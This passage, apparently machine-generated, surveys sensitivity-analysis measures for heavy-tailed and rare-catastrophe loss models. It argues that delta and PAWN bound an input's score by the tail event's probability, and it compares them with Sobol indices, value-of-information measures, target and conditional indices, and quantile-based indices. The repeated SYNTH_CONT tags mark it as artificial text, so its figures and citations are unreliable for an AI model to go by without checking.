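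The maximum budworm density had an index of 0.58, the growth rate of branches had 0.22, and the other eight inputs had between 0.03 and 0.04. Chiani and colleagues report that only one of those eight, T_E, rose slightly above the dummy. But their printed indices are 0.031 for T_E and 0.041 for another input, K_E, so the order among the weak inputs is doubtful. A plot of the separation before averaging showed that the two leading inputs mattered mostly at extreme values, especially low ones. The inputs are all uniform over narrow ranges, so this application does not test how the index behaves under heavy tails. *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture* (2026) uses the same three-part index and a dummy input to study the cost of policies that support machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

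There is no quantile formula for outputs with many dimensions, like the budworm curve, so the software has to search for the optimal transport plan. A faster method adds a penalty that favours spread-out plans, but the index is then positive even when the input and output are independent. In a test with known answers, a large penalty kept the ranking correct but raised the indices by more than 0.25 on average.

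### One moment at a time

Dell’Oca, Riva and Guadagnini (2017), in *Moment-based metrics for global sensitivity analysis of hydrological systems*, object that a moment-independent measure packs every change in a distribution into one number, which hides what kind of change occurred. They use four indices instead, for the mean, the variance, the skewness (asymmetry) and the kurtosis (weight in the tails). Each has the same form. For a moment M,

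AMAMᵢ = E[ | M(Y) − M(Y | Xᵢ) | ] / | M(Y) |

Where M(Y) is zero, as the skewness of a symmetric output is, they leave out the division.

Taking absolute values prevents increases and decreases from cancelling. The variance index equals the first-order Sobol index only if learning the input never raises the variance. In the trading-firm example, position size has a first-order index of zero but a variance index of 1.20, ten times that of running costs. The mean index suits expected loss well and needs only a finite mean. In the A × B example, it is 0.99 for B and 0.77 for A.

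The kurtosis index, which Dell'Oca and colleagues recommend for risk analysis, exists only for a tail index above 4, because kurtosis uses fourth powers. Skewness needs a tail index above 3 and variance one above 2. As tails get heavier, the indices therefore fail in order from the highest moment down, starting with kurtosis, the measure designed to describe the tail.

Estimates become unreliable even earlier, because the sampling error of an average of k-th powers has a finite variance only if the moment of order 2k exists. A stable estimate of the fourth moment therefore needs a tail index above 8. Dell'Oca and colleagues used 500,000 runs to get all four moments to converge, even though their models did not have heavy tails. They also found that a fast approximation of a model may have to be more accurate for the higher moments. Gamboa and colleagues considered another family of indices,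 which raise the shift in the conditional mean to higher powers. They judged these indices unattractive in practice because they become unstable as the power increases and need more model runs.

When the tail index is below 2, the sample kurtosis depends mostly on the sample size. At a tail index of 1.1, it averages about 0.45 times the number of runs, or 4,500 for a sample of 10,000 and 90 for a class of 200. An irrelevant input therefore gets a kurtosis index of about 0.98, which leaves almost no room for an influential input to score higher.

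### How the measures compare

The table describes the exact indices, before any estimation error. "Zero only under independence" refers to one input considered alone.

| Measure | Zero only under independence? | Same on a log scale? | Moments that must be finite | Weight of rare large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | yes | yes | none | probability only |
| PAWN | yes with the mean or maximum, no with the median | yes | none | probability only |
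| Mutual information | yes | yes | none, but the index may be infinite | probability only, with more weight on large ratios |
| Chi-square index | yes | yes | none, but the index may be infinite | probability only, with most weight on large ratios |
| Cramér-von Mises | yes | yes | none | probability only, and very little in the top 1% |
| HSIC with Gaussian kernels | yes | no | none | size counts up to a few bandwidths |
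| Transport, absolute distance | yes | no | mean | proportional to the distance moved |
| Transport, squared distance | yes | no | variance | proportional to its square |
| Moment-by-moment indices | no | no | the moment in question | rises with the order of the moment |

No measure, in the table or elsewhere, can both keep its value when losses are put on a log scale and reflect the size of a catastrophe. An increasing transformation can raise the worst loss from $1 billion to $1 trillion without changing any smaller loss, and a monotone-invariant measure must have the same value before and after.

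## Why whole-distribution measures can miss the tail

Delta and PAWN are defined for every loss distribution, even one with an infinite mean, and a few enormous losses do not make them unstable. For these reasons they have a reputation for handling heavy tails. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* describes moment-independent methods as better suited to outputs that are skewed, heavy-tailed or multi-peaked. Chen and Li cite two comparisons, on a crop model and a hydrological model, in which PAWN separated the influential inputs better than variance-based methods when the output was highly skewed.

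A stable measure can still give a very low score to an input that drives the tail. An input's delta and mean PAWN index have an upper bound set by the probability of the outcomes it affects. If those outcomes are rare, both scores are close to zero, even when those outcomes account for most of the expected loss.

### The limit on delta and PAWN

Suppose an input affects only the size of losses above some level c, which occur with probability p. Learning the input's value tells the analyst more about how large those losses will be, but does not change the probability of exceeding c or the distribution of smaller losses.

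Delta is an average of total variation distances, each of which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Any event A has a part at or below c and a part above it. The part at or below c is equally likely before and after the analyst learns the input. The part above c has a probability between 0 and p in both cases. The probability of A therefore changes by at most p:

| P(A) − P(A | Xᵢ = x) | ≤ p

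This holds for every event and every value x, so delta is at most p. PAWN uses only events of the form "the loss is at most y", so it is also at most p, whether the analyst uses the mean, the median or the maximum.

For a Pareto loss with a tail index of 1.1, the worst 0.1% of outcomes account for 53% of the expected loss. An input that affects only the size of those losses has a delta of at most 0.001.

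Many tail drivers also change the chance of reaching the tail, and for them the limit is 2p. The proof relies on the fact that the total variation distance between two distributions is the lowest probability with which two random variables that follow them can differ (Gibbs and Su, 2002, *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*). Suppose that, outside an event of probability p, the loss Y equals a quantity Y₀ that does not depend on the input. The distance between the distributions of Y and Y₀ is then at most p. Given that the input equals x, the event has probability p(x), so the distance between the distribution of Y₀ and the conditional distribution of Y is at most p(x). The distance between the unconditional and conditional distributions of Y is therefore at most p + p(x), which averages 2p over the input. Delta and the mean PAWN index cannot exceed 2p, but the maximum PAWN index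 can, because p(x) may be close to 1 at a rare value of the input.

This limit helps explain why, in Chen and Li's fire-spread model, delta needed higher wind speeds than the Sobol index did to rank wind first. When the Sobol index began to rank wind first, the wind crossed the threshold in about 5.5% of cases, so wind's delta could not exceed 0.11 however fast the resulting fires were. Delta ranked wind first only when the wind crossed the threshold in 21% of cases.

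Gibbs and Su repeat an example from the mathematician Richard Dudley in which a loss of n occurs with probability 1/n, and otherwise there is no loss. The expected loss stays at 1 as n grows, even though the probability of a loss approaches zero. The total variation and Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances between this distribution and a guarantee of no loss are both 1/n, so when n is one million, each is one in a million. The Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability moves, is 1 for every n.

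### Yes-or-no catastrophes

Some models only output whether a catastrophe occurs. Let p be its overall probability and p(x) its probability once input i is known to equal x. Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019), in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures*, show that delta then reduces to

δᵢ = E[ | p(Xᵢ) − p | ]

The mean PAWN index has the same value, because the cumulative distributions can differ at only one point.

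Derennes and colleagues note that this quantity cannot exceed 2p and call the limit a drawback. The exact maximum is slightly lower, at 2p(1 − p). Since p(x) lies between 0 and 1 and averages p, its average distance from p is greatest when it takes only the values 0 and 1. It then equals 1 with probability p, at a distance of 1 − p, and 0 with probability 1 − p, at a distance of p, so the average distance is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

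For a catastrophe with a probability of one in a thousand, the maximum delta is 0.002, which an input reaches only if it determines with certainty whether the catastrophe happens. If the event instead had a probability of one half, the maximum would be 0.5, and a delta of 0.002 would be negligible. An analyst therefore needs to know how likely the event is to interpret a delta.

If the output is the estimated probability of catastrophe, the ceiling depends on how the analyst spreads belief over the parameters. In the earlier example, there is a 5% chance that the pessimistic parameters are correct (catastrophe probability 0.5) and a 95% chance that the optimistic ones are (0.001). If a single input determines which set is correct, its delta is 0.047 when the output is whether the catastrophe occurs and 0.095 when the output is the probability of catastrophe. The second figure depends only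 on the 5% and 95%, so it would be the same if the catastrophe probability under the pessimistic parameters were 0.002, although those parameters would then supply about a tenth of the overall probability instead of 96%.

### Two Pareto tails

An input can have a small delta even when it affects the whole distribution. Suppose a loss follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, and the analyst considers tail indices of 1.05 and 1.2 equally likely. The expected loss is 21 with the first index and 6 with the second, a difference of a factor of 3.5.

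The two densities cross once, where y^0.15 = 1.2/1.05, at a loss of about 2.44. The probability of exceeding that loss is 39.3% with an index of 1.05 and 34.4% with an index of 1.2, so the total variation distance between the distributions is 0.049. The unconditional distribution lies halfway between them, 0.025 from each, so delta is about 0.025. PAWN has the same value with any of its three statistics, because the densities cross only once and both values of the input give the same distance.

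Expected loss behaves differently because, for losses that cannot be negative, it equals the area under the survival curve P(Y > y). The difference of 15 between the two means is the area between the two survival curves, and 86% of that area lies above a loss of 1,000. The vertical gap there is at most 0.0005, but it shrinks so slowly that the area is large. PAWN uses only the largest vertical gap, which occurs at a loss of 2.44, less than half the smaller mean.

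An unimportant input can easily score higher. Suppose the minimum loss is also uncertain, and equally likely to be 1 or 1.1. The expected loss differs by only 10% between the two cases. But losses between 1 and 1.1 are common if the minimum is 1 and impossible if it is 1.1, so the minimum has a delta of 0.051, twice that of the tail index.

### A loss model with four inputs

The next model combines a rare catastrophe with a small ordinary loss:

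Y = X₄ + 1,000 × X₁X₂X₃

X₄ is the ordinary loss, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are conditions such as the failure of a safeguard. Each equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and all four inputs are independent. The catastrophe requires all three conditions, so its probability is 0.001. The catastrophe adds 1 to the expected loss and the ordinary loss adds 0.5, so the catastrophe accounts for two thirds of the expected loss of 1.5.

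| Measure | Each condition (X₁, X₂ or X₃) | Ordinary loss (X₄) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in expected loss | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| First-order index | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Total-order index | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| Delta | 0.0018 | 1 |
| PAWN (mean) | 0.0018 | 0.75 |
| First-order index, logarithm of loss | 0.0005 | 0.94 |
| Total-order index, logarithm of loss | 0.05 | 0.94 |

If the condition holds, the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.01 and the expected loss to 10.5. If it does not, catastrophe is impossible and the expected loss is 0.5. These values differ from the overall expected loss of 1.5 by 9 and 1, for a weighted average difference of 1.8. Learning X₄ changes the expected loss by at most 0.5, and by 0.25 on average.

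**Variance.** The catastrophe contributes 999 to the variance of Y, and the ordinary loss contributes 1/12. The mean of Y given one condition has a variance of 9, so the first-order index is 0.009. The total-order index is high because each condition determines whether the catastrophe occurs when the other two hold. The other two hold in 1% of cases, where the variance of the loss is 90,000, so the average remaining variance is 900 out of 999. X₄ does not interact with the conditions, so its first-order and total-order indices are the same.

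When a condition holds, 0.9% of the probability moves from ordinary losses to catastrophic ones. When it does not hold, 0.1% moves the other way. Delta, the average distance, is 0.1 × 0.009 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0018. The widest gap between the cumulative distributions, which PAWN uses, is the same size because all the probability moves across the range from 1 to 1,000, where no losses occur.

X₄ has the highest possible delta because the loss can only be x or 1,000 + x once X₄ is known to equal x, while any exact loss has probability zero under the unconditional distribution. For PAWN, the conditional cumulative distribution jumps from 0 to 0.999 at x, while the unconditional one rises steadily from 0 to 0.999 as the loss goes from 0 to 1. The widest gap between them is 0.999 times the larger of x and 1 − x, which averages about 0.75.

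The natural logarithm of X₄ has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, because ordinary losses close to zero have large negative logarithms. A catastrophic loss occurs once in a thousand cases, and its logarithm is about 6.9, less than eight units above that mean. The variance of log Y is therefore only 1.06, and X₄ explains 94% of it.

Interactions do not explain the low deltas, because the three conditions together determine whether the catastrophe happens, and their joint delta is still only 0.002. The result also does not depend on X₄ being the only source of ordinary losses. If the ordinary loss were the sum of a hundred equally important normal inputs, each input would have a delta of about 0.032, roughly 18 times the delta of each condition.

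The loss in this model never exceeds 1,001, so all its moments are finite and it has no power-law tail. Delta and PAWN fail here because rare outcomes dominate the expected loss, which can happen even when the loss is bounded.

### The case for monotone invariance

Delta and PAWN stay the same under any increasing transformation of the output. Their proponents see this as a strength, partly because analysts rarely know how decision-makers value outcomes. A company might regard a loss of $2 billion as twice as bad as a loss of $1 billion, or as much more than twice as bad because the larger loss would bankrupt it. Baucells and Borgonovo (2013), in *Invariant Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, recommend invariant measures to investors because the results are the same for every utility function over the output. Castaings and colleagues likewise point out that the exact form of a utility function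 is often hard to assess, whereas requiring it to be monotonic is standard.

Another reason to want invariance is that the same output can be measured on different scales. Seismologists can describe an earthquake by its magnitude or by the energy it releases, which increases about 32-fold with each step in magnitude. It seems odd that the most important input should depend on which scale the analyst chose. Invariance also helps analysts who take logarithms to steady their estimates. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, warn that measures without it may lead to misleading deductions after such a transformation.

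The argument from units does not justify full monotone invariance. Converting dollars to euros, or deaths to thousands of deaths, multiplies every loss by a constant, which leaves Sobol indices unchanged. Monotone invariance is a much stronger property, because it requires a measure to stay the same under any change that keeps the losses in the same order.

The argument from unknown utility depends on whether utility ranks only certain outcomes or also gambles. Castaings and colleagues say that any two monotonic functions of the output are equivalent representations of a decision-maker's preferences. That is true of two increasing functions when the outcomes are certain, but the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility they invoke also ranks gambles. Someone who minimises expected loss prefers a 1% chance of losing 500, which has an expected loss of 5, to a certain loss of 10. If harm is instead the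 square of the loss, the gamble has an expected harm of 2,500 and the certain loss a harm of 100, so someone who minimises expected harm prefers the certain loss. The two preferences differ even though both harm functions increase with the loss. Only linear rescaling is sure to preserve choices between gambles, which are the choices that matter in risk analysis.

### The case against

Expected loss depends on the scale of the output, which does not affect an invariant measure. Suppose the four-input model counts deaths. If the catastrophe kills a billion people instead of a thousand, expected deaths rise from 1.5 to about a million, but every delta and PAWN value in the table stays the same.

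Delta combines all the changes in probability into one number. Someone who knows that the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 and that the inputs have deltas of 1 and 0.0018 cannot tell which input affects the catastrophe. This makes it difficult to defend delta on the grounds that sensitivity analysis should describe how the probabilities change and leave the stakes to the decision-maker.

The size of the catastrophe can also change which input should rank first. Let the catastrophe add harm H, in units where the worst ordinary loss is 1. Learning a condition changes the expected harm by 0.0018 × H on average, and learning X₄ changes it by 0.25. The conditions therefore matter more than X₄ when H is above 139 and less when it is below. No measure that gives the same ranking for every H can be right in both cases. An analyst who is unsure about the harm function could compute the ranking for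 several plausible ones. These rankings will often agree, because estimates of a thousand and a million times the worst ordinary loss are both above 139.

### Bounded utility

If harm has a ceiling, the limit that delta places on payoffs with a finite range also applies to harm. On average, learning an input's value then changes expected harm by at most delta times the range of possible harms, so an input with a tiny delta would seem safe to ignore.

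In the four-input model, the range is 1,001, so a condition with a delta of 0.0018 can change the expected loss by at most 1.8 on average. The actual change is about that large, which is more than the expected loss of 1.5. For X₄, the limit is 1,001 but the actual change is 0.25. The limit is correct for both inputs, but it is almost exact for the conditions and about 4,000 times too high for X₄, so ranking the inputs by it puts them in the wrong order.

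A low enough ceiling on harm justifies ranking X₄ first. If no disaster can be more than ten times as bad as the worst ordinary loss, each condition changes expected harm by only about 0.02 on average. But to reach that conclusion, the analyst has to know roughly where the ceiling is, which monotone invariance was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The value of information

A different defence appeals to decisions. Borgonovo and colleagues, in *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, define the value of learning an input as the expected improvement from being able to choose an action afterwards. If L_a is the loss under action a, this value is

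εᵢ = min over a of E[L_a] − E[ min over a of E[L_a | Xᵢ] ]

Suppose the owner of the four-input system can pay 5 to rule out the catastrophe. Without further information, paying is not worthwhile, because the catastrophe adds only 1 to the expected loss. If the owner learns that one condition holds, the catastrophe adds 10, so paying 5 saves a net 5. This happens in 10% of cases, so learning whether the condition holds is worth 0.5, a third of the expected loss. Learning X₄ is worth nothing for this decision.

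The order reverses when the decision is about ordinary losses. If the owner can pay 0.6 to remove the ordinary loss, learning X₄ is worth 0.08, because the owner will pay only when X₄ exceeds 0.6. Learning a condition is worth nothing. Delta therefore gives the right order for this decision but not for the other one.

When the output is normally distributed, the measures agree more closely. Borgonovo and colleagues analysed a payoff that was a weighted sum of 21 correlated normal inputs, where the decision was whether to accept the payoff or take zero. The inputs formed three groups, with deltas of 0.212, 0.084 and 0.102. The paper gives their information values as 0.265, 0.002 and 0.001, which would rank the last two groups in the opposite order to delta. If every input has a mean of 1 instead of the stated 0, the first two values are correct and the third is 0.010, so 0.001 appears to be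 a misprint. With that correction, both measures rank the groups in the same order, but an input in the top group has 27 times the information value of one in the next group and only twice the delta.

Analysts often do not know what decision a model will inform. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, suggest treating the forecast as the decision. A scoring rule scores a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is "proper" if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The value of an input is then the expected gain in score from learning it before making the forecast.

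Under this approach, the right measure depends on what the analyst reports. If the analyst reports a mean and is scored by negative squared error, the information value is Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]), the numerator of the first-order index. If the analyst reports a density and is scored by its logarithm at the actual outcome, the information value is the mutual information. If the analyst reports a cumulative distribution, a common choice of score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Its information value is the expected squared difference between the unconditional and conditional cumulative distributions, integrated over all losses.

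In the four-input model, whether a condition or X₄ has the higher information value depends on what is reported. When the mean is reported, a condition has a value of 9 and X₄ has 0.083. When the whole distribution is reported and scored by CRPS, a condition has 0.009 and X₄ has 0.17. CRPS responds to the size of the loss, but it squares the gaps between cumulative probabilities, so a rare catastrophe counts for little. The catastrophic loss would have to be about 18,500 before a condition overtook X₄. A score that works well for the whole distribution may therefore give little reason to study the tail.

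Borgonovo and colleagues knew of no scoring rule that always produces delta and conjectured that none exists. But they proved that, when there are finitely many events to learn about, delta is the value of information under some utility function. This function depends on the joint distribution of the inputs and output, and they describe the result as offering limited reassurance. The result gives no reason to think that delta reflects a particular decision-maker's preferences. Chen and Li chose the mean as PAWN's statistic because it can have an information-value interpretation, so a difference in statistic between PAWN and delta cannot explain why their PAWN values are higher.

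Borgonovo and colleagues compared several reports on Level E, the nuclear-waste model that Castaings and colleagues also used. The output was a person's annual radiation dose 300,000 years in the future. The mean dose was about 20,000 times the median, so a small share of cases accounted for most of the expected dose. For each report, Borgonovo's team listed the inputs that scored at least a third as high as the top input.

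| Report or measure | Inputs listed, in order |
|---|---|
| Median | water velocity in the first rock layer |
| 95% quantile | stream flow, water velocity |
| Mean | water velocity and stream flow (similar), then three others |
| Density, logarithmic score | water velocity |
| Delta | water velocity, stream flow |

Delta identified the two inputs that matter most to the mean dose but not the other three on that list, which are the length of the first layer and how strongly each of the two layers retains neptunium and its decay products. It also ranked water velocity above stream flow, although the 95% quantile depends more on stream flow. Delta can therefore identify important inputs even when the mean is far above the median. In Level E, unlike in the four-input model, the inputs that affect the high doses also affect the ordinary ones.

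### The question delta answers

Borgonovo introduced delta to find the parameter that most influences a decision-maker's state of knowledge about the output. Castaings and colleagues describe the same aim as a bet on which input, once known, would cause the greatest expected change in the output's distribution. Delta is the expected size of that change, where size means the largest shift in the probability of any event, regardless of the event's consequences.

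In the four-input model, delta correctly ranks X₄ first. Someone who knows X₄ can predict the exact loss correctly 999 times out of 1,000, whereas someone who knows only that a condition holds still has a 99% chance of seeing an ordinary loss and knows nothing more about its size. This ranking is sensible for an insurer forecasting next year's routine claims, but an insurer using it to decide how much capital to hold against ruin would direct research towards an input that has no influence on ruin. Castaings and colleagues regard delta and the Sobol indices as complementary.

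Delta can also test whether an input matters at all when the others remain unknown, since it is zero only if the output is independent of the input. But analysts have only estimates of delta, which are rarely exactly zero even when the true value is. Castaings and colleagues added an input with no effect to the Ishigami function and estimated its delta with a sampling plan that reuses the same runs for every input. With 10 to 80 base points, the error was between about 0.09 and 0.18. In the four-input model, each condition's true delta is at least 50 times smaller than that error, so an analyst who used such estimates to discard unimportant inputs could easily discard all three causes of the catastrophe.

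## Measures aimed at the tail

In the four-input model, delta and PAWN gave tiny scores to the three causes of the catastrophe because the catastrophe is rare. An analyst who cares about catastrophes can apply the same distances to a narrower question, such as whether the loss passes a threshold. The analyst can also measure how an input changes a summary of the tail, such as a high quantile or the expected shortfall. Most of these measures require choosing a threshold or a confidence level, and some require choosing the size of a stress. These choices can affect how the inputs rank.

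### Whether a catastrophe happens and how bad it is

Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, distinguished two kinds of sensitivity for a critical region of the output, such as all losses above a level c. Target sensitivity is an input's influence on whether the output falls in the region. Conditional sensitivity is an input's influence on the output when only cases in the region are considered.

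Target and conditional sensitivity analysis can both use almost any measure described so far. For target sensitivity, the analyst replaces the loss with an indicator that is 1 inside the critical region and 0 outside it. For conditional sensitivity, the analyst keeps the loss but discards every run whose loss falls outside the region.

Target and conditional indices can rank inputs in opposite orders. In the four-input model, three conditions together cause a loss of 1,000, and X₄ adds an ordinary loss between 0 and 1. If the critical region is losses above 100, a loss falls in it only when all three conditions hold, so each condition has a total-order target index of 0.90 and X₄ has an index of zero. Inside the region, the conditions no longer vary and the loss is 1,000 + X₄, so X₄ has a conditional index of 1 and the conditions have zero.

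The conditional index is a share of the variation inside the region, and here the loss varies only between 1,000 and 1,001, so an index of 1 does not make X₄ worth studying. An analyst should therefore report the spread of losses inside the region next to any conditional index.

The target ranking depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it | Total-order target index, each condition | Total-order target index, X₄ |
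|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1,000.5 | 0.05% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Any threshold from 1 up to 1,000 gives the same result as 100, because no losses occur in between. Most models have no such gap, so the analyst should repeat the calculation at several thresholds.

Raguet and Marrel trace target sensitivity to a 1980 paper by Spear and Hornberger on environmental models. Spear and Hornberger's method, regional sensitivity analysis, splits the runs into those inside and outside the critical region and computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between an input's distributions in the two groups. In the four-input model, this distance is 0.90 for each condition and zero for X₄. The method needs only one split of the sample, but it examines one input at a time and can miss inputs that act only together.

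### Experiments with the two notions

Raguet and Marrel tested both notions on the output min(N, U), where N is a standard normal input and U is uniform between 0 and 1. They set the threshold at 0.62, which the output exceeds in about 10% of cases, and drew 100 samples of 1,000 runs each. They computed Sobol indices, HSIC and mutual information.

N was much more important than U to the output as a whole, because N can fall far below zero and U cannot. N also ranked first for target sensitivity, but by a smaller margin, with exact first-order target indices of 0.31 for N and 0.18 for U. U ranked first inside the critical region, where it lies between 0.62 and 1 while N has no upper limit. The smaller of the two determines the output, and U is smaller in about 79% of cases there.

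Their other test used the Ishigami function with a coefficient of 5 on sin² X₂ and a threshold of 6.31. For the whole output, X₁ ranked first, and X₂ and X₃ were roughly level. X₂ alone can contribute at most 5, too little to pass the threshold, and its target sensitivity was far below that of X₁ and X₃. X₃ dominated above the threshold, where its fourth power makes the output change steeply.

These experiments show that the rankings can differ, but the critical region contained a tenth of all cases. Raguet and Marrel acknowledge that the measures still need testing at low critical probabilities and on real data.

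The choice of underlying measure also matters. Target HSIC uses a kernel that depends on whether two outputs fall on the same side of the threshold. If the kernel equals 1 when they do and 0 when they don't, HSIC equals 2p² times the squared kernel distance between the input's distribution inside the critical region and its overall distribution, where p is the probability that the output falls in that region. The usual normalisation still leaves a factor of about p, so a small value may only mean that the event is rare. In the Ishigami test, target HSIC differed little from ordinary HSIC.

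The conditional version of HSIC takes all its averages over cases in the critical region. Its bandwidth should suit the losses in that region, since one chosen for ordinary losses may treat every pair of catastrophic losses as completely different.

Conditioning also complicates Sobol indices because it can make independent inputs dependent. For example, if two inputs must sum to more than 100 and one is small, the other must be large. The output variance then no longer divides neatly among the inputs. Raguet and Marrel suggest a hybrid that keeps the original independent inputs and replaces every output outside the region with the average output inside it. In the four-input model, the hybrid total-order index is 1 for X₄ and 0.90 for each condition, so it combines the two questions and can't be used to answer either one.

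An indicator also discards information about how close outputs outside the region are to the threshold. Raguet and Marrel tried a smooth weight that is 1 inside the region and falls exponentially with distance below the threshold. It made the conditional estimates more precise, but for the min(N, U) model the target version of mutual information was the same as the ordinary version. The cause is monotone invariance. Their estimator uses only ranks, and the weight rises with the output everywhere below the threshold, so 90% of the outputs keep their original order.

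### Two tail versions of delta

Derennes and colleagues removed the 2p limit on the delta of a yes-or-no catastrophe by rewriting that delta with Bayes' theorem:

E[ | p(Xᵢ) − p | ] = 2p × TV( Xᵢ, Xᵢ | Y > c )

The target version of delta is the total variation (TV) distance between an input's overall distribution and its distribution among the catastrophes. It lies between 0 and 1 however rare the event is. In the four-input model, each condition holds in 10% of all cases and in every catastrophe, so its target delta is 0.90, compared with an ordinary delta of 0.0018.

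Target delta also corrects the ranking in the earlier Pareto example, where the uncertain minimum loss (1 or 1.1) had twice the delta of the uncertain tail index (1.05 or 1.2). With a threshold of 1,000, the target deltas are 0.24 for the tail index and 0.03 for the minimum. With a threshold of one million, the target delta for the tail index rises to 0.39, because nearly nine out of ten losses above that threshold come from the heavier tail.

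The conditional delta is the ordinary delta computed only on losses above a threshold. If the variance of Pareto losses is infinite, it remains infinite above the threshold, because those losses follow a Pareto distribution with the same tail index. Like the ordinary delta, the conditional delta still exists in that case but measures only probabilities. In the same example, with a threshold of 1,000, the conditional delta for the tail index is about 0.02, although the average loss above the threshold is 21,000 with one index and 6,000 with the other.

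Derennes and colleagues generate one sample of catastrophes with a rare-event sampler, then estimate both the target delta and the conditional delta from it without further model runs. For the target delta, they fit a density to each input's values in the sample and compare it with the input's original density. For the conditional delta, they fit a joint density to the ranks of the input and the output within the sample. This density is flat if the two are independent, and its average departure from flatness gives the conditional delta.

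The simplest test is Y = X₁ when X₁ is at most 3, and Y = X₁ + |X₂| when X₁ is above 3. The inputs are normal with mean zero and variances 1 and 5, and failure means Y above 3. X₁ alone determines whether failure occurs, and X₂ mostly determines how far Y exceeds the threshold. For X₁ and X₂ respectively, the exact target deltas are 0.9987 and 0, and the estimates were 0.9997 and 0.03. The exact conditional deltas are 0.078 and 0.769, and the estimates were 0.093 and 0.720.

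The method did worse on Y = X₁ + X₂² with standard normal inputs and a threshold of 15. X₁ has the larger ordinary delta, 0.49 compared with 0.30, but a conditional delta of only 0.001. The tail of X₂² is nearly exponential, so the distribution of the excess above 15 hardly depends on X₁. The estimate for X₁ was 0.072, about 70 times too high, because the simulated failures were not fully independent. A longer run of the sampler reduced it to 0.021. The ranking was right both times, but a small estimate of conditional delta may be mostly error.

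A model of a falling rocket stage gives the clearest evidence that ordinary delta can mislead. The stage separates from its launcher and falls into the ocean. Failure means landing too far from the predicted spot, which happens about 1.4 times in 10,000. The six inputs are errors in the conditions at separation and in the drag, and the table gives the estimates for four of them.

| Input | Delta | Target delta | Conditional delta |
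|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuth (compass direction) | 0.183 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| Velocity | 0.154 | 0.82 | 0.085 |
| Flight path angle | 0.068 | 0.58 | 0.041 |
| Drag | 0.040 | 0.38 | 0.028 |

Of the six inputs, azimuth ranked first by delta but last by both of its tail versions. An engineer who relied on delta would improve the azimuth measurement first, which would barely change the failure probability.

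In a model of a mass on two springs, target Sobol indices ranked the inputs in the same order as target delta, but on a very different scale. The force applied to the mass had a target delta of 0.92 and a first-order target Sobol index of 0.03. No single input could cause failure alone, and a first-order index stays small when an input only makes a rare event somewhat less rare. Target delta can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. If a catastrophe happens when the fractional part of X₁ + X₂ exceeds 0.999, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, each input is still uniform among the catastrophes, so its target delta is zero and only a total-order target index detects its influence.

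### Quantiles before and after learning an input

Financial regulators and engineers often state requirements as quantiles. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Quantile based global sensitivity measures*, average the distance between the quantile of the loss and the same quantile once an input is known:

E[ | VaR_q(Y) − VaR_q(Y | Xᵢ) | ]

A second version squares the distance. Analysts usually divide each input's sensitivity value by the sum over all inputs. A quantile exists however heavy the tail is, but the average distance can still be infinite.

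For a sum of independent normal inputs, the normalised squared quantile measure at the median equals the first-order Sobol index. Away from the median, it also reflects inputs that change only the spread. In the model X₁X₃ + X₂X₄, where X₁ and X₂ have mean zero, X₃ and X₄ have first-order indices of zero, but their quantile measures rose sharply at very high and very low quantile levels, and the measure for X₃ almost reached that for X₂.

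In other tests the level made little difference. On Iman's fault tree, Kucherenko and Song's measures gave the same ranking as Sobol indices and delta, with X₂ first. This supports the view that Borgonovo's 2007 delta ranking, which put X₆ first, was an estimation error.

Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2021), in *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis*, prefer an index that Fort and others introduced in 2016. It uses a contrast function, which is a penalty for a wrong forecast:

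ψ(y, θ) = (y − θ) × (q − 1{y ≤ θ})

Here θ is the forecast, y is the actual loss, and 1{y ≤ θ} is 1 if the loss is at most θ and 0 otherwise. Each dollar of underestimation costs q and each dollar of overestimation costs 1 − q. With q at 99%, underestimation is 99 times as costly, and the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the 99% quantile. The index is the share of this lowest penalty that learning the input removes on average:

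Sᵢ(q) = 1 − E[ min over θ of E[ψ(Y, θ) | Xᵢ] ] / min over θ of E[ψ(Y, θ)]

With a squared error as the penalty, the same formula gives the first-order Sobol index.

Despite its name, the index can also be written in terms of expected shortfall. The lowest expected penalty equals (1 − q) × (ES_q(Y) − E[Y]), so

Sᵢ(q) = ( ES_q(Y) − E[ES_q(Y | Xᵢ)] ) / ( ES_q(Y) − E[Y] )

It therefore measures how far learning an input lowers the expected shortfall on average, and it needs only a finite mean.

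Both approaches have exact values for Lagnoux's example, the difference X₁ − X₂ between two exponential inputs, in which X₁ produces the large losses.

| Level | Contrast index, X₁ and X₂ | Average quantile distance, X₁ and X₂ | Average squared distance, X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 1.09 and 1.09 |
| 70% | 0.45 and 0.20 | 0.71 and 0.69 | 1.02 and 1.09 |
| 99% | 0.80 and 0.06 | 2.96 and 0.69 | 9.54 and 1.09 |

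Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps object that the quantile distances are hard to interpret because those of X₂ are constant at all levels above the median. Despite this, the absolute distance ranks X₁ first at every level above the median, as the contrast index does. The squared distance, however, wrongly ranks X₂ first at every level between the median and about 84%.

The contrast index works well in one of the earlier heavy-tailed examples, where a Pareto input with tail index 1.5 multiplies a lognormal input. Sobol indices of the logarithm rank the lognormal input first. As the level approaches 100%, the contrast index approaches 1 for the Pareto input and 0.22 for the lognormal one.

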